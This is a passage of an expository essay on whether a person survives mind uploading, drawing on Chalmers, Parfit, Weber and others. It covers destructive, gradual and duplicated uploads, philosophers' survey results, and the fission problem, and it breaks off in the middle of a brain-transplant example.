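# Loss, duplication and distortion of the self in mind uploading

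## What it would mean to move a mind to a computer

Mind uploading is the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer, by reproducing the brain's workings in software or new hardware. In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones without breaking "the continuity of consciousness", and science fiction writers took up the idea from the 1950s. Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical study in 1989. Researchers still use the plan and vocabulary of *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). The plan is to scan a particular brain's structure in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. *Whole Brain Emulation* lists back-up copies and "digital immortality" among the attractions, provided that the worries about individual identity can be resolved.

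Ruth, a hypothetical patient, is seventy-four and dying. She has agreed to let a clinic scan her brain and run the result on a computer. Here, "the upload" means the resulting digital mind, which may or may not be Ruth. Her plan could fail in four ways.

Ruth may die, and the clinic then switches on either someone else, who has her memories and sincerely believes she is Ruth, or a program that feels nothing. Or Ruth may become several people, so that two wake up, each remembering her childhood and expecting to go home to her house. A stranger possibility is that her consciousness is divided, and the computer runs what looks from outside like one Ruth but contains two or more separate streams of experience. Philosophers already disagree about something similar in living people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, some think that cutting the main connections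 between the brain's hemispheres leaves two people sharing one body, and others reject this. Lastly, Ruth may survive but be changed, with a decade of memories missing or a shorter temper.

A clinic could rule out loss, duplication or distortion and still face the other two. A flawless copy of Ruth does not prevent a second one, and Ruth could survive without being duplicated and still be badly damaged.

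### Emulating a brain and imitating a person

Everything depends on what the clinic builds. Sandberg and Bostrom separate emulation from simulation, and they give the distinction a mathematical form. Describe a system by an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next under some rule f as inputs I arrive, and by an output O that depends on the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

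A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the first system if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance, however it computes them. It emulates the first only if it also produces those outputs in the same way, meaning that F is the same as the first system's rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

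If an upload had to behave exactly as the original brain would, no brain could be uploaded. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the original and the copy do different things. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. The upload would then do things that Ruth might have done. It would be wrong to expect more, since Ruth herself might act differently if she could start the same morning again.

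A chatbot trained on Ruth's papers falls well short of this. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions very well, but a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the brain that wrote it, and the model has no access to anything the writer left out. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI "personality clones", makes a related conjecture that what resists cloning is the fact that things have been at stake for the person, rather than what the person knows or how they sound. The paper proposes experiments to test this.

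Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as an emulation if it has the right kinds of parts and processes, such as accurate wiring, cell types and connections that change with experience. They treat how closely it matches the living brain as a separate measurement, so an emulation of Ruth could still be a poor likeness of her.

No one has emulated a human or any other mammal. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2024 simulation with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, but its makers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan. The mouse cortex in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* has nearly ten million neurons and was built from general databases rather than from one mouse. Eon Systems has put a model of a fruit fly's brain into a virtual body, but the mouse is still a future goal for the company, according to Futurism's *Researchers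 Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

### Four ways to do it

Chalmers (2014) notes in *Mind Uploading* that many people expect destructive uploading to become feasible first. Laboratories already carry out most of the steps on small animals or small pieces of tissue. While the animal is alive, researchers record as much of its brain activity as they can, because a map of the wiring does not show how strongly or how fast the neurons fire. After the animal dies, they fix the brain with chemicals, remove it and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. They image every section with electron microscopes. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron across sections, and people correct its mistakes. This yields a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses (the junctions where one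 neuron signals to another), fit the equations to the recordings, attach the model to a simulated or robotic body, and run it.

The order of events is unsettling for Ruth because, between the slicing and the first run, she does not exist and there is only data about her. The procedure would be the same whether that gap lasted an hour or fifty years.

Gradual uploading avoids the gap. In Chalmers's version, a tiny robot attaches itself to a neuron in Ruth's living brain, copies its function and replaces it, perhaps using a radio link to a computer outside that does the neuron's work. The robot then moves on to another neuron. Ruth could be awake and talking throughout, but none of her original neurons would be left at the end, so this method also destroys the brain, though slowly. Chalmers considers it the safest form of uploading. Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that it will come early, because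 the machinery would have to scan and connect to a living, changing brain at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre while the brain keeps working. Anyone who could do that could already scan a brain by taking it apart. Gradual uploading will therefore probably arrive late, and someone in Ruth's position cannot wait for it.

A nondestructive scan would produce an upload and leave Ruth as she was, but it faces physical obstacles. Sandberg and Bostrom find that MRI is the only way of imaging a brain from outside that could meet the requirements even in principle, and it probably cannot meet them in practice. The thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, while the random drift of water molecules in living tissue blurs MRI images at about 7.7 micrometres, some 150 times coarser. One group got below 4 micrometres with a miniature receiver coil, but it took 30 hours, and a living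 brain does not stay still that long. In cats, each heartbeat moves the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres. The alternative is to put recording devices inside the brain, perhaps a trillion of them. The fibre network that would carry their data out would fill about 30 cubic centimetres, or some 41% of the volume of blood in the brain.

None of this protects Ruth from duplication, because a destructive scan leaves a file that the clinic can run as often as it likes.

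Reconstruction from records needs no scan of a whole brain. Chalmers imagines a far more capable intelligence working from whatever a dead person left, such as medical images, genetic material, video, letters and the testimony of friends. He thinks this limited evidence might reveal a lot, since all human brains are built on the same plan. But if the records contain only what Ruth saw, said and did, a great many different brains would fit them. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, spread among 10^22 possible connections, and that a lifetime of recording holds less than 2 × 10^14 bits. That is at most two bits per synapse, which leaves none to specify which neurons each synapse joins. Detailed brain images would rule out many of the candidates, but the better the images, the closer this method comes to scanning the brain and building the upload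 later.

### Being the same and being exactly alike

Even if the clinic does everything right and the upload is like Ruth in every respect, that likeness is not enough to make it Ruth. Two things are qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike, and numerically identical if they are one and the same thing. Twins who were alike down to the last molecule would be qualitatively identical, but they would still be two people. Chalmers points out that if someone killed Ruth and spared her perfect twin, Ruth would die, however much comfort she might take in the twin's survival.

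The upload could still be Ruth. Its memories came from her life, unlike the twin's, and many philosophers think this causal link is what counts.

The opposite confusion occurs when people say that a friend is "not the same person" after a stroke. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, people who say this assume that she still exists but has changed a great deal. Ordinary speech badly blurs the difference between Ruth being altered and Ruth being dead.

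What, then, does it take for one person to go on existing? The answers fall into three families.

On biological views, a person continues for as long as a certain living thing does, regardless of memory or character. That thing is usually the whole organism, though on some versions it is the brain. Ruth was once a foetus with no mental life, and she could go on existing in a vegetative state. Software is not an organism, so slicing her brain kills her no matter how good the model is. But if surgeons moved Ruth's brain into another body, those who identify her with the organism would have to say that she stayed behind with an empty head, and most of them admit that this is hard to believe.

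Psychological views have had the most support among philosophers since the early twentieth century. On these views, Ruth is whoever inherits her memories, beliefs, intentions and character through an overlapping chain of the right kind of causes. The chain allows for forgetting, since an old woman may remember nothing of her student days but still remember being a lawyer who remembered them. Whether Ruth could survive uploading depends on which causes are of the right kind. Sydney Shoemaker accepts that copying the state of one brain into another would transfer the person. Peter Unger, who also holds a psychological view, denies it. Psychological views also face a problem if two later beings inherit Ruth's psychology equally well. Some philosophers respond by counting only the closest continuer, the later being who is most closely related to the earlier person.

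According to further-fact views, identity is something beyond all the facts about bodies and minds. In the best-known version, a person is an immaterial soul or pure ego. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls this the "Simple View". In a related version that does not require souls, continuity of body and mind is good evidence that Ruth has survived but does not always guarantee it. On either version, two clinics could carry out the same procedure on two patients, with no difference in the scans, and only one of them might survive.

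In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned toward a psychological view of personal identity, 17% a biological view and 12% a further-fact view. The rest, more than a third, were undecided, were unfamiliar with the issue, thought there was no fact of the matter, or gave some other answer.

### Three questions about the upload

Ruth wants to know whether she will survive. Chalmers splits this into two questions, whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be her. A third question is whether it will be an accurate copy. People often treat an answer to one of these as an answer to the others. Sandberg and Bostrom list them as separate levels of success. "Individual brain emulation" concerns accuracy, but it requires less than the name suggests. The model's activity must resemble that of Ruth's brain more than any other brain's, and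 it must keep most of her memories and skills. A "mind emulation" has the same kind of experiences she would have had. A "personal identity emulation" is a true continuation of her, so she has reason to care about its future as she does about her own.

An accurate upload might not be conscious. Suppose the upload is a functional isomorph of Ruth's brain, meaning that each of its parts plays the same causal role as a part of the original. It will talk and laugh as she did. Functionalists about consciousness think it will also feel as she did, because in their view consciousness depends on causal organisation. Others hold that consciousness is essentially biological, and that the upload would therefore feel nothing. Chalmers sides with the functionalists, while granting that nobody knows how any physical system, neurons included, gives rise to experience. This dispute is separate from the one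 about identity, though the two are easy to confuse because both have a "biological" side. Someone can believe that the upload would feel everything Ruth felt and also that Ruth died during the procedure.

An upload could be accurate and conscious and still not be the original person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment in which a machine reads a person's complete physical state and builds a perfect duplicate in a second box. Two people wake, both conscious and with the same apparent memories. Both are sure they walked in that morning, but only one of them did.

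A conscious upload need not be accurate either. A bad scan might preserve what all human brains have in common and lose what was unique to Ruth's. If functionalism is true, the clinic would then have made a conscious stranger who could learn and hold a conversation but had none of her memories.

A person can survive an upload that doesn't reproduce their mind accurately. If Ruth's brain is gradually replaced and a slight error wipes out her memory of her marriage, her husband may well grieve and say that he has lost her, even though she is still alive.

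The remaining combination, the same person without consciousness, is the hardest to accept. Chalmers thinks that if only an unconscious upload remains, Ruth arguably does not exist at all. But anyone who believes that a person can live on in a vegetative state already accepts that she might survive the loss of her consciousness. The gradual replacement might stop halfway, after Ruth's experience has gone but with the implants keeping her body breathing and even speaking. On the biological view, Ruth would still be alive because the organism would be.

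Engineers have taken on only one of the three questions, accuracy. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside their criteria for consciousness and identity as poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues also leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their review. A clinic could meet every technical target in both documents and still be unable to tell Ruth whether she will wake up.

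## Does the person die when the original brain is destroyed?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines travelling to Mars by teletransporter. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine builds an exactly similar body out of new matter. The man who steps out remembers pressing the button on Earth and feels that he has just arrived. He may be the traveller, or he may be a replica who doesn't know that the traveller died on Earth.

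Ruth's clinic would do much the same to her. Chalmers, who extends Parfit's reasoning to uploading, notes that the teletransporter reproduces a body molecule for molecule, while uploading keeps only the brain's functional organisation and puts it in a different material. Someone who doubts that an upload would be conscious therefore has little reason to doubt that a teletransported person would be. If we set that doubt aside, both cases raise the question of whether the person who wakes up is the original.

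Chalmers sets out two arguments that reach opposite answers. Both are valid, so at least one of them must have a false premise.

### When the original is still alive

Suppose a clinic uploads Chalmers ("Dave") without harming him. BioDave, with the original body and brain, gets up from the table, and DigiDave wakes in the computer. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that DigiDave is some sort of copy. Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's possessions and friends, and the obvious reason is that BioDave is Dave. The argument runs:

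1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

If this is right, the clinic kills Ruth when it slices her brain, and then it makes someone else who resembles her.

The second premise is attractive because the clinic could make DigiDave in the same way in both cases. A closest-continuer theorist will still deny it, because on that theory DigiDave is Dave only when no better candidate exists. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what a technician had done to the original body in another room, which many people find hard to accept.

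Denying the first premise also creates a problem, because BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave as DigiDave does. If both are Dave, they are identical to each other, even when one is walking and the other has no legs. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to call the case fission, in which Dave survives as both without being identical to either, though this works only if one person can become two.

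People often defend the first premise by imagining the procedure from the inside. You lie on the table, nothing seems to happen, and you still see through your old eyes while a copy wakes up elsewhere. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, objects that this is circular, because it already uses "you" for the person with the old body. In a neutral telling, two people wake up. One sees the clinic and feels that the procedure failed, while the other finds herself in a new body and feels that it worked. Wiley is right that nobody can settle the matter by consulting only the first of them. But the premise has other support, since BioDave has Dave's living body and brain, which never stopped working. Someone who thinks identity depends on that body and brain can defend the premise without appealing to how either person felt.

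In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that if the mere possibility of a surviving original discredits scan-and-copy, it discredits gradual replacement as well. Engineers could in principle adapt gradual replacement so that it, too, left the original brain unharmed.

### One per cent a month

Suppose that each month surgeons replace 1% of Dave's original brain with a silicon circuit that does exactly what the tissue did, so that after 100 months none of the original brain is left. Chalmers assumes that Dave's consciousness stays the same throughout, though whether it would is a separate dispute. Let Daveₙ be the person after n months, so Dave₀ is the original.

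1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is identical to Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀ is identical to Dave.

The second premise only applies, repeatedly, the rule that if a is b and b is c, then a is c, so the argument depends on the first premise. Replacing 1% of a brain does not seem to kill someone. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a brain to treat epilepsy, and as Wiley and Koene remark, doctors and families say without hesitation that the patient survived. If a critic insists that one of the monthly operations is fatal, Chalmers can divide it into smaller ones, until the critic has to say that replacing a single neuron killed Dave. Everyone loses neurons, so by that standard any of us might already have died without noticing.

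A critic might say instead that survival comes in degrees. Daveₙ would survive almost entirely in Daveₙ₊₁ but less and less in later Daves, so the operations would slowly kill him. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains is also replaced over the years, and that the critic would have to wonder whether this is slowly killing all of us.

Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, rejects the argument that a self survives if its brain is replaced gradually. He criticizes a version by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which a man named Jack acquires one implant after another and finally swaps his entire brain for electronics. Hauskeller points out that water at 20 degrees Celsius stays liquid when cooled by one degree. Someone might conclude that one degree never makes a difference, and go on believing so until the water froze. In the same way, a self might survive many replacements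 and then disappear at some critical point.

The freezing example shows that a series of small steps can end in a sudden and real change, so the first premise could be false, but it gives little reason to think so. Freezing has a mechanism, in which the molecules lock into a crystal, and a visible result. In Dave's case, each new part does the same job as the old one, so Hauskeller has to explain a sudden change in, say, the sixty-third month by something other than how the brain works. He suggests that the self may be inseparable from the organic material in which it developed, which may be true but is the point in dispute.

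Hauskeller objects more convincingly that Jack's last step, in which his brain is scanned and the information stored in a computer, copies him, whereas the earlier steps only changed him. Chalmers's version has no copying step, so it avoids this objection, but for the same reason it does not yet help Ruth, whose clinic is offering a scan.

To reach her case, Chalmers speeds the process up. If Dave survives over 100 months, it is hard to see why he should not survive over some hours, with the neurons replaced one at a time. The hours can become minutes and then seconds, and at the limit the whole brain goes at once:

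1. Dave survives as Dave₁₀₀ in gradual uploading.
2. If he does, he survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.
3. So Dave survives as DigiDave in instant uploading.

Chalmers thinks a pessimist should attack the second premise by arguing that the intermediate stages carry identity from the old system to the new. In the gradual version, each new part joins a working brain that is already Dave's, while the instant version never has a mixed brain for a new part to join. Most of us reason this way about the ship of Theseus. If its owners replace its planks one by one, we call it the same ship, but we would call a duplicate built from scratch a new ship.

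The question about the ship may only be about how to use a word, and Hauskeller agrees with Chalmers on this. It makes no difference to a ship whether we call it the same one afterwards, but Ruth either wakes up or doesn't, whatever we call her. If the intermediate stages matter for her, someone has to explain what difference they make.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the slow method?

Wiley and Koene think that nobody can explain why gradual replacement would save the patient but a destructive scan would kill her, as some people believe, even if both work perfectly. To make the comparison fair, they imagine that both procedures produce the same artificial brain, identical down to the last atom and built from billions of prosthetic neurons. They then describe an intermediate procedure, instantaneous replacement, in which a prosthetic neuron settles next to each biological one and learns its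 behaviour. When someone throws a switch, all the prosthetic neurons take over at once.

Wiley and Koene first compare instantaneous replacement with a scan, which seem to differ in distance. They quote the philosophers Corabi and Schneider (2012), who object that a person would have to jump from the brain to the computer, and that such motion is "oddly discontinuous". For Corabi and Schneider, a person is a thing that has properties, so it has to get from one place to the other. Wiley and Koene answer that replacement inside the skull involves jumps as well, because a neuron's function passes to a device whose centre lies 10 to 100 micrometres away without crossing the space between. If distance mattered, either there would be an exact limit beyond which the upload was somebody else, or identity would fade with distance, so that one of two brains that matched atom for atom might be 80% Ruth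 and the other 30%.

Wiley and Koene also add up the jumps of all the neurons and get a total of hundreds or thousands of kilometres, which makes a few metres across a room look trivial. This is unconvincing, because if a million people each take one step, none of them has travelled far. But their argument doesn't need the sum, since it holds as long as some displacement always occurs.

The remaining comparison, between instantaneous and slow replacement, concerns speed. Replacing a brain in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day would mean about a million a second. If the patient dies when replacement is too fast, there must again be a sharp limit or a gradual blend between survival and death, even though the finished brains are identical. Wiley and Koene conclude that neither distance nor speed matters, because that is the simpler theory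 and no test could detect the difference. Ruth therefore survives both procedures or neither. They believe that she survives both, but a pessimist could accept their reasoning and conclude that even the slow method is fatal.

The best reply comes from Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*. We already believe that whether an ordinary object survives having its parts replaced depends on how quickly it happens. A car's owner still has the same car if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but she has a new car if the mechanics throw away every part overnight and assemble the same model from new ones. According to Weber, this is because a thing lasts only if its earlier states cause its later states from within, which philosophers call immanent causation. A new part can contribute to this once it has been incorporated into the object, which takes time.

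Weber illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become incorporated and count as old. If r parts are replaced in each unit, about 3r parts are new at any moment, and the other 100 − 3r are old parts that contribute to the object's next state. Replacing one part per unit leaves 97 old parts, replacing five leaves 85, and replacing ten leaves 70. At 34 parts per unit, the whole object would be replaced before any new part had been incorporated. In instantaneous replacement, old parts contribute nothing to the next state. Weber concludes that gradual uploading involves one continuing brain that slowly turns from tissue into silicon, while instantaneous replacement and scanning each destroy one brain and supply another.

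Weber also questions whether identical products must have the same status. Identity also depends on causal history, and the histories of these brains differ.

Weber doesn't say how long a prosthetic neuron would need to become part of a brain, only that it does so by taking part in the brain's work. If that took one minute, even the one-day procedure would have only about 60 million neurons at a time that were not yet part of the brain, out of 86 billion, or less than 0.1%. Ruth could then survive a very fast replacement. Weber also accepts that, at some speed, survival must either end sharply or become indeterminate. He finds neither option attractive, but points out that we already face the same problem with cars and trees.

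Even so, he has shown that it is consistent to prefer the slow method. Whether that preference is correct depends on an older disagreement about what kind of cause has to link Ruth to her successor. On the narrow psychological view, which Weber calls the nearest thing to a standard one, a continuing brain must provide the link. On the wide view any cause will do, including a scan. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, describes a choice where this difference matters. A patient with hours to live can have her brain scanned, so that a supercomputer runs her mind and controls a new body, or she can have a dangerous transplant of her own brain into a new body. On the narrow view she should choose the transplant however bad the odds, and on the wide view she should choose whichever operation is more likely to work.

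### The unbroken stream

Many people reject scanning for a simpler reason than immanent causation. They think Ruth's stream of consciousness will stop when the clinic fixes her brain, and that any stream that starts later will be a different one.

Chalmers uses the idea of a stream of consciousness to support gradual uploading. He supposes that the patient is awake throughout, and argues that replacing a few neurons will not interrupt her consciousness from one moment to the next. If it is continuous from each moment to the next, it is continuous throughout, so there is a single stream and the original person survives. On this argument, an unbroken stream is enough for survival. It does not follow that a broken one is fatal, and medicine supplies good evidence that it is not.

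Sleep is a poor counterexample to the claim that a person survives only if brain activity continues, because the sleeping brain is active. General anaesthesia is a better one, though some activity continues. *Killed by Bad Philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) describes an operation for aneurysms that surgeons cannot otherwise reach. They cool the patient's body and brain to about 10 degrees Celsius and stop the blood flow. The neurons stop communicating for up to an hour, and then the team warms the patient and restarts the heart. Surgeons have used the technique on a limited scale since the late 1950s, and Hayworth refers to hundreds of reports of patients who went on to lead high-functioning lives. Wiley also cites people whom doctors revived up to an hour after they drowned in nearly freezing water. Neurons stop firing below about 21 degrees, and some of these patients had been colder than 14.

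In Hayworth's story, a man refuses an operation on his aneurysm because he believes he would cease to exist when his brain activity stopped. A week later the aneurysm bursts and kills him. Hayworth thinks people who reject uploading are making the same mistake.

The patients are strong evidence that a person can survive a complete stop in brain activity. Someone could still insist that each patient died on the operating table and that a successor woke up with the same memories. No recovery could refute this, because the successor would behave exactly as the patient would have. But it would imply that a woman who recovered is only a few years old and has never met her own parents, and hardly anyone who talks about streams of consciousness accepts that.

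The operation shows much less about uploading, because the same brain starts again. During that hour, the patient's neurons and synapses stay in place in the same organism. Biological theorists can say that she survived, and so can Weber, because the later states of her brain develop from its earlier ones. So can the philosopher Barry Dainton, who, as Wiley explains, requires only that the potential for continuous experience be preserved. Ruth's brain, by contrast, will be in slices. The hypothermia cases answer the objection that Ruth cannot survive a gap, but not the objection that she cannot survive the loss of her brain. To answer the second objection, Hayworth would need a patient who had recovered in a different brain, and whether anyone could do that is what is in dispute.

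Chalmers separates the two objections with a pair of cases, both involving a brain that has been in cold storage for decades. If doctors repair the brain and restart it, people would naturally say that the person has woken from a long coma. If doctors scan the brain and never restart it, people will judge the resulting upload as they judge any other. The gap could be equally long and the stored information the same in both cases.

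Hayworth has another argument, meant to supply the missing step. He distinguishes a person's "point of view" self, which is what she is experiencing at the moment, from her "memory" self, which is the memories, skills and habits stored in the wiring of her brain. The momentary self contains very little that is hers alone. Two people who stand in the same corner of a room have nearly the same view, and one person's happiness feels much like another's. Ruth's memory self makes her different from everybody else, so in Hayworth's view copying it and running the copy preserves her. He cites Clive Wearing, who lost his memories of past events to brain damage and filled notebooks with announcements that he had just become conscious for the first time, but who seemed entirely normal while playing the piano.

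Wearing's case suggests that a feeling of continuity is a bad guide to how much of a person is left. But it is hard to reconcile with Hayworth's conclusion, since most of us would say that Wearing survived his illness even though he lost a large part of the store. Being unique is also different from being the same individual, as Ruth's perfect twin showed. Hayworth himself says that science cannot determine which self to identify with and that each person has to choose, which makes his argument advice about what to care about.

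### Thing or pattern

Most pessimists think a person is a particular thing, while most optimists think she is a pattern that different things can carry. Wiley and Koene compare a person to a book. Burning a copy of *Ulysses* doesn't destroy the novel, which exists wherever its text does. If Ruth is like the novel, she survives a destructive scan because the upload carries the same pattern.

Hauskeller replies that the comparison leaves out the reader. Two people could read *Ulysses* at the same pace, so absorbed that neither has any other thought. Their minds would be exactly alike while they read, but there would still be two of them. A mind always belongs to someone, and copying everything in Ruth's mind would not make the copy's owner Ruth.

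This argument is persuasive against the view that similarity alone makes two minds one, but less so against psychological views, which also require the right causal link. The two readers in Hauskeller's example did not get their thoughts from each other, whereas Ruth's upload would get all its initial thoughts from Ruth.

He also denies that people are their minds. He argues that when he is unconscious, he still breathes and his blood still flows, so he is still there although his mind is blank. He is not his brain either, because his brain is just one of his organs. The only selves we have ever met are bodies that act in the world, and he thinks uploading could at best continue a "stripped-down, rudimentary self".

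That is close to the biological view. Weber points out that someone who holds this view can still accept some kinds of uploading. Gradual replacement affects only the brain, and if the rest of the body stays alive, the organism may survive with an artificial brain much as it would with an artificial heart. This does little for Ruth, because her body is dying. On the biological view she will die with it, even if the circuits that replaced her brain keep running and producing speech. The main weakness of the view is still what it implies about brain transplants.

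*Should You Upload Your Mind?* (Gäb, 2023) is pessimistic because it argues that we cannot know whether an upload would be the same person. What matters to Gäb in survival is that some future experiences will be his, and he calls whatever makes them his the "minimal self". Suppose a cable made your brain mirror his consciousness. When he looked at a flower, you would see and feel exactly what he did, yet there would be two experiences, and one of them would be yours. So the content of an experience does not determine whose it is, and in Gäb's view neither does the brain it occurs in. Because nobody has a theory of what does, he calls uploading "a shot in the dark", although he thinks a dying person should probably upload anyway.

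If Gäb is right, the uncertainty about uploading extends to ordinary survival. He admits that he doesn't know how his minimal self persists from one day to the next, but says he knows that it does because he goes on having experiences that are his. An upload with the same apparent memories would say the same about yesterday. If memory is good evidence that he survived last night, he needs a reason to dismiss it in the upload's case. He can't easily appeal to having woken up with the same brain, because he has just argued that the brain is not what makes an experience his.

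### What philosophers and practitioners believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the answers of 1,785 professional philosophers whom they surveyed in 2020. On mind uploading, 54.2% accepted or leaned toward the answer that it is death and 27.5% that it is survival, while 18.4% gave some other answer. Opinion on the teletransporter was much more evenly divided:

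| Procedure | Death | Survival | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 54.2% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter, new matter | 40.1% | 35.2% | 24.8% |

Doubts about consciousness may explain part of the difference. A philosopher who thinks that software feels nothing will probably call uploading death, whatever she believes about identity, but she has no such reason to call teletransportation death. Only 33.0% of those who answered a separate question favoured functionalism about consciousness. The survey described uploading as "brain replaced by digital emulation", which could mean a scan or a gradual replacement, so the figures cannot show how many philosophers share Weber's preference for the gradual method.

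Only 23% of the philosophers whom Bourget and Chalmers invited completed the survey. Uploading was one of the additional questions, which the software assigned to a random sixth of respondents and which others could choose to answer. About a thousand people answered it. In the 2009 survey, 38% called teletransportation survival and 31% called it death. The later results don't show that philosophers have since turned against teletransportation, because the later survey covered a much wider group of departments and left out people who skipped the question. Bourget and Chalmers warn against comparing the totals directly.

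Philosophers' answers in 2009 closely followed their theories of identity. Chalmers reports that those with a psychological view favoured survival over death by 67% to 22%, those with a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%, and those with a further-fact view favoured death by 47% to 33%.

People who work on preserving the dead for possible revival are more hopeful. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in this field on whether an emulation of the best possible quality would be a genuine revival with continuity of experience. Of 22 respondents, 13 mostly or fully expected that it would be and three leaned that way, a total of 73%. Five at least leaned against, and one was unsure.

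That 73% is sixteen people, and the sample was not neutral. McKenzie and colleagues recruited respondents through their own professional networks and from the speakers at a biostasis conference. They sent 46 invitations, and fewer than half of the recipients replied. Several of the researchers work for preservation organisations or helped to found them, and they acknowledge that people who choose this field are likely to be optimistic about it. The result is also harder to interpret because respondents who had no interest in being preserved were told to answer as someone they knew who had signed up. Cryonicists as a group seem less sure. In an earlier survey that McKenzie and colleagues cite, only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

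## Whether one person can become two

Both surveys asked about a single upload. But suppose the clinic runs the file from Ruth's scan twice. The scan destroys her brain, and the next morning the clinic starts two uploads, A and B. Both remember Ruth's childhood, and both have those memories because her brain had them. A wakes in a simulated room that overlooks the sea, and B in one that overlooks a garden. Anyone who thinks that a good upload is the person it came from now faces a contradiction:

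1. Ruth is identical to A.
2. Ruth is identical to B.
3. So A is identical to Ruth. (This follows from 1 because identity is symmetric: if x is y, then y is x.)
4. So A is identical to B. (This follows from 3 and 2 because identity is transitive: if x is y and y is z, then x is z.)
5. But A is looking at the sea and B is not, so A is not identical to B.

The logic is hard to fault. Wiggins (1967), in *Identity and Spatio-Temporal Continuity*, defends Leibniz's law, which says that if x is y, whatever is true of x is true of y. The transitivity of identity follows from this law. If x is y and y is z, then "is identical to z" is true of y, so it must also be true of x. Someone who rejects step 4 therefore has to say that a thing can lack one of its own properties, which Wiggins finds about as credible as a contradiction.

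Wiggins also rejects the view that A and B could be the same person but different running programs. If A and B are the same person, everything true of A is true of B. A is the same program as A, so B must be the same program as A. When people seem to describe a case like this, Wiggins thinks they are confusing a thing with what it is made of. If repairs slowly replaced the stone of Cleopatra's Needle with concrete, the landmark would outlast the stone, but only because the two were never identical.

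The derivation relies on three assumptions, and the problem may lie in one of them. The first is that inheriting Ruth's psychology through a scan is enough to be Ruth. The second is that only one person lay down on the clinic's table. The third is that a person is a particular thing, like a chair, rather than something that can exist in many copies, like a novel. Philosophers call a case like Ruth's fission, because two later people continue one earlier person equally well, and they disagree about which assumption to drop.

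### Guy Fawkes and the two brothers

The problem is older than the idea of scanning brains. In a 1957 paper that Futility Closet's *Guy Incognito* (2011) quotes, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with a different character and without some memories of his own past. He claims to remember the life of Guy Fawkes, who plotted to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. Everything historians can check turns out to be right, and some of the rest explains things that had puzzled them. This is not enough to show that Fawkes has come back to life in Charles's body. If Charles could change in this way, his brother Robert could do so at the same time, and they could not both be Fawkes, because he would then be in two places at once.

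According to *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971), Williams based this "reduplication argument" on the principle that we should assert an important judgement in one case and deny it in another only on importantly different grounds. Charles has the same grounds for claiming to be Fawkes whether or not Robert has woken up with the same memories. Since Charles is not Fawkes when there are two of them, he is not Fawkes when there is only one. Williams concluded that a person cannot continue without the same body. By this reasoning, even a single upload would not be Ruth, because the clinic could have made another.

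An optimist about uploading might object that nothing connects Charles to Fawkes, and that personal identity requires the right kind of causal link. That requirement rules out Charles being Fawkes, but both A and B have such a link to Ruth.

A better reply is that bodies can divide too. Pomona College's *Physical and psychological fission* (1999) raises the possibility of splitting a body so that each half goes on working, as happens when an amoeba divides. If the mere possibility of duplicates disqualifies psychological continuity, it should also disqualify bodily continuity. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, makes a similar point about a dining table. If a meteor smashes half of the table and carpenters rebuild that half, most people say that the table has survived. If two siblings instead saw the table in half and each has the missing half rebuilt, the two resulting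 tables have equal claims to be the old one. The reduplication argument is therefore a problem for almost anything that lasts through time, and it gives no special reason to prefer bodily continuity to psychological continuity.

### Half a brain each

Wiggins begins with a story by Sydney Shoemaker. Surgeons remove the brains of two men, Brown and Robinson, to operate on them, and an assistant puts Brown's brain into Robinson's head. The man who wakes up recognises Brown's wife, recounts Brown's past as his own and knows nothing of Robinson's. Many of us would say he is Brown.

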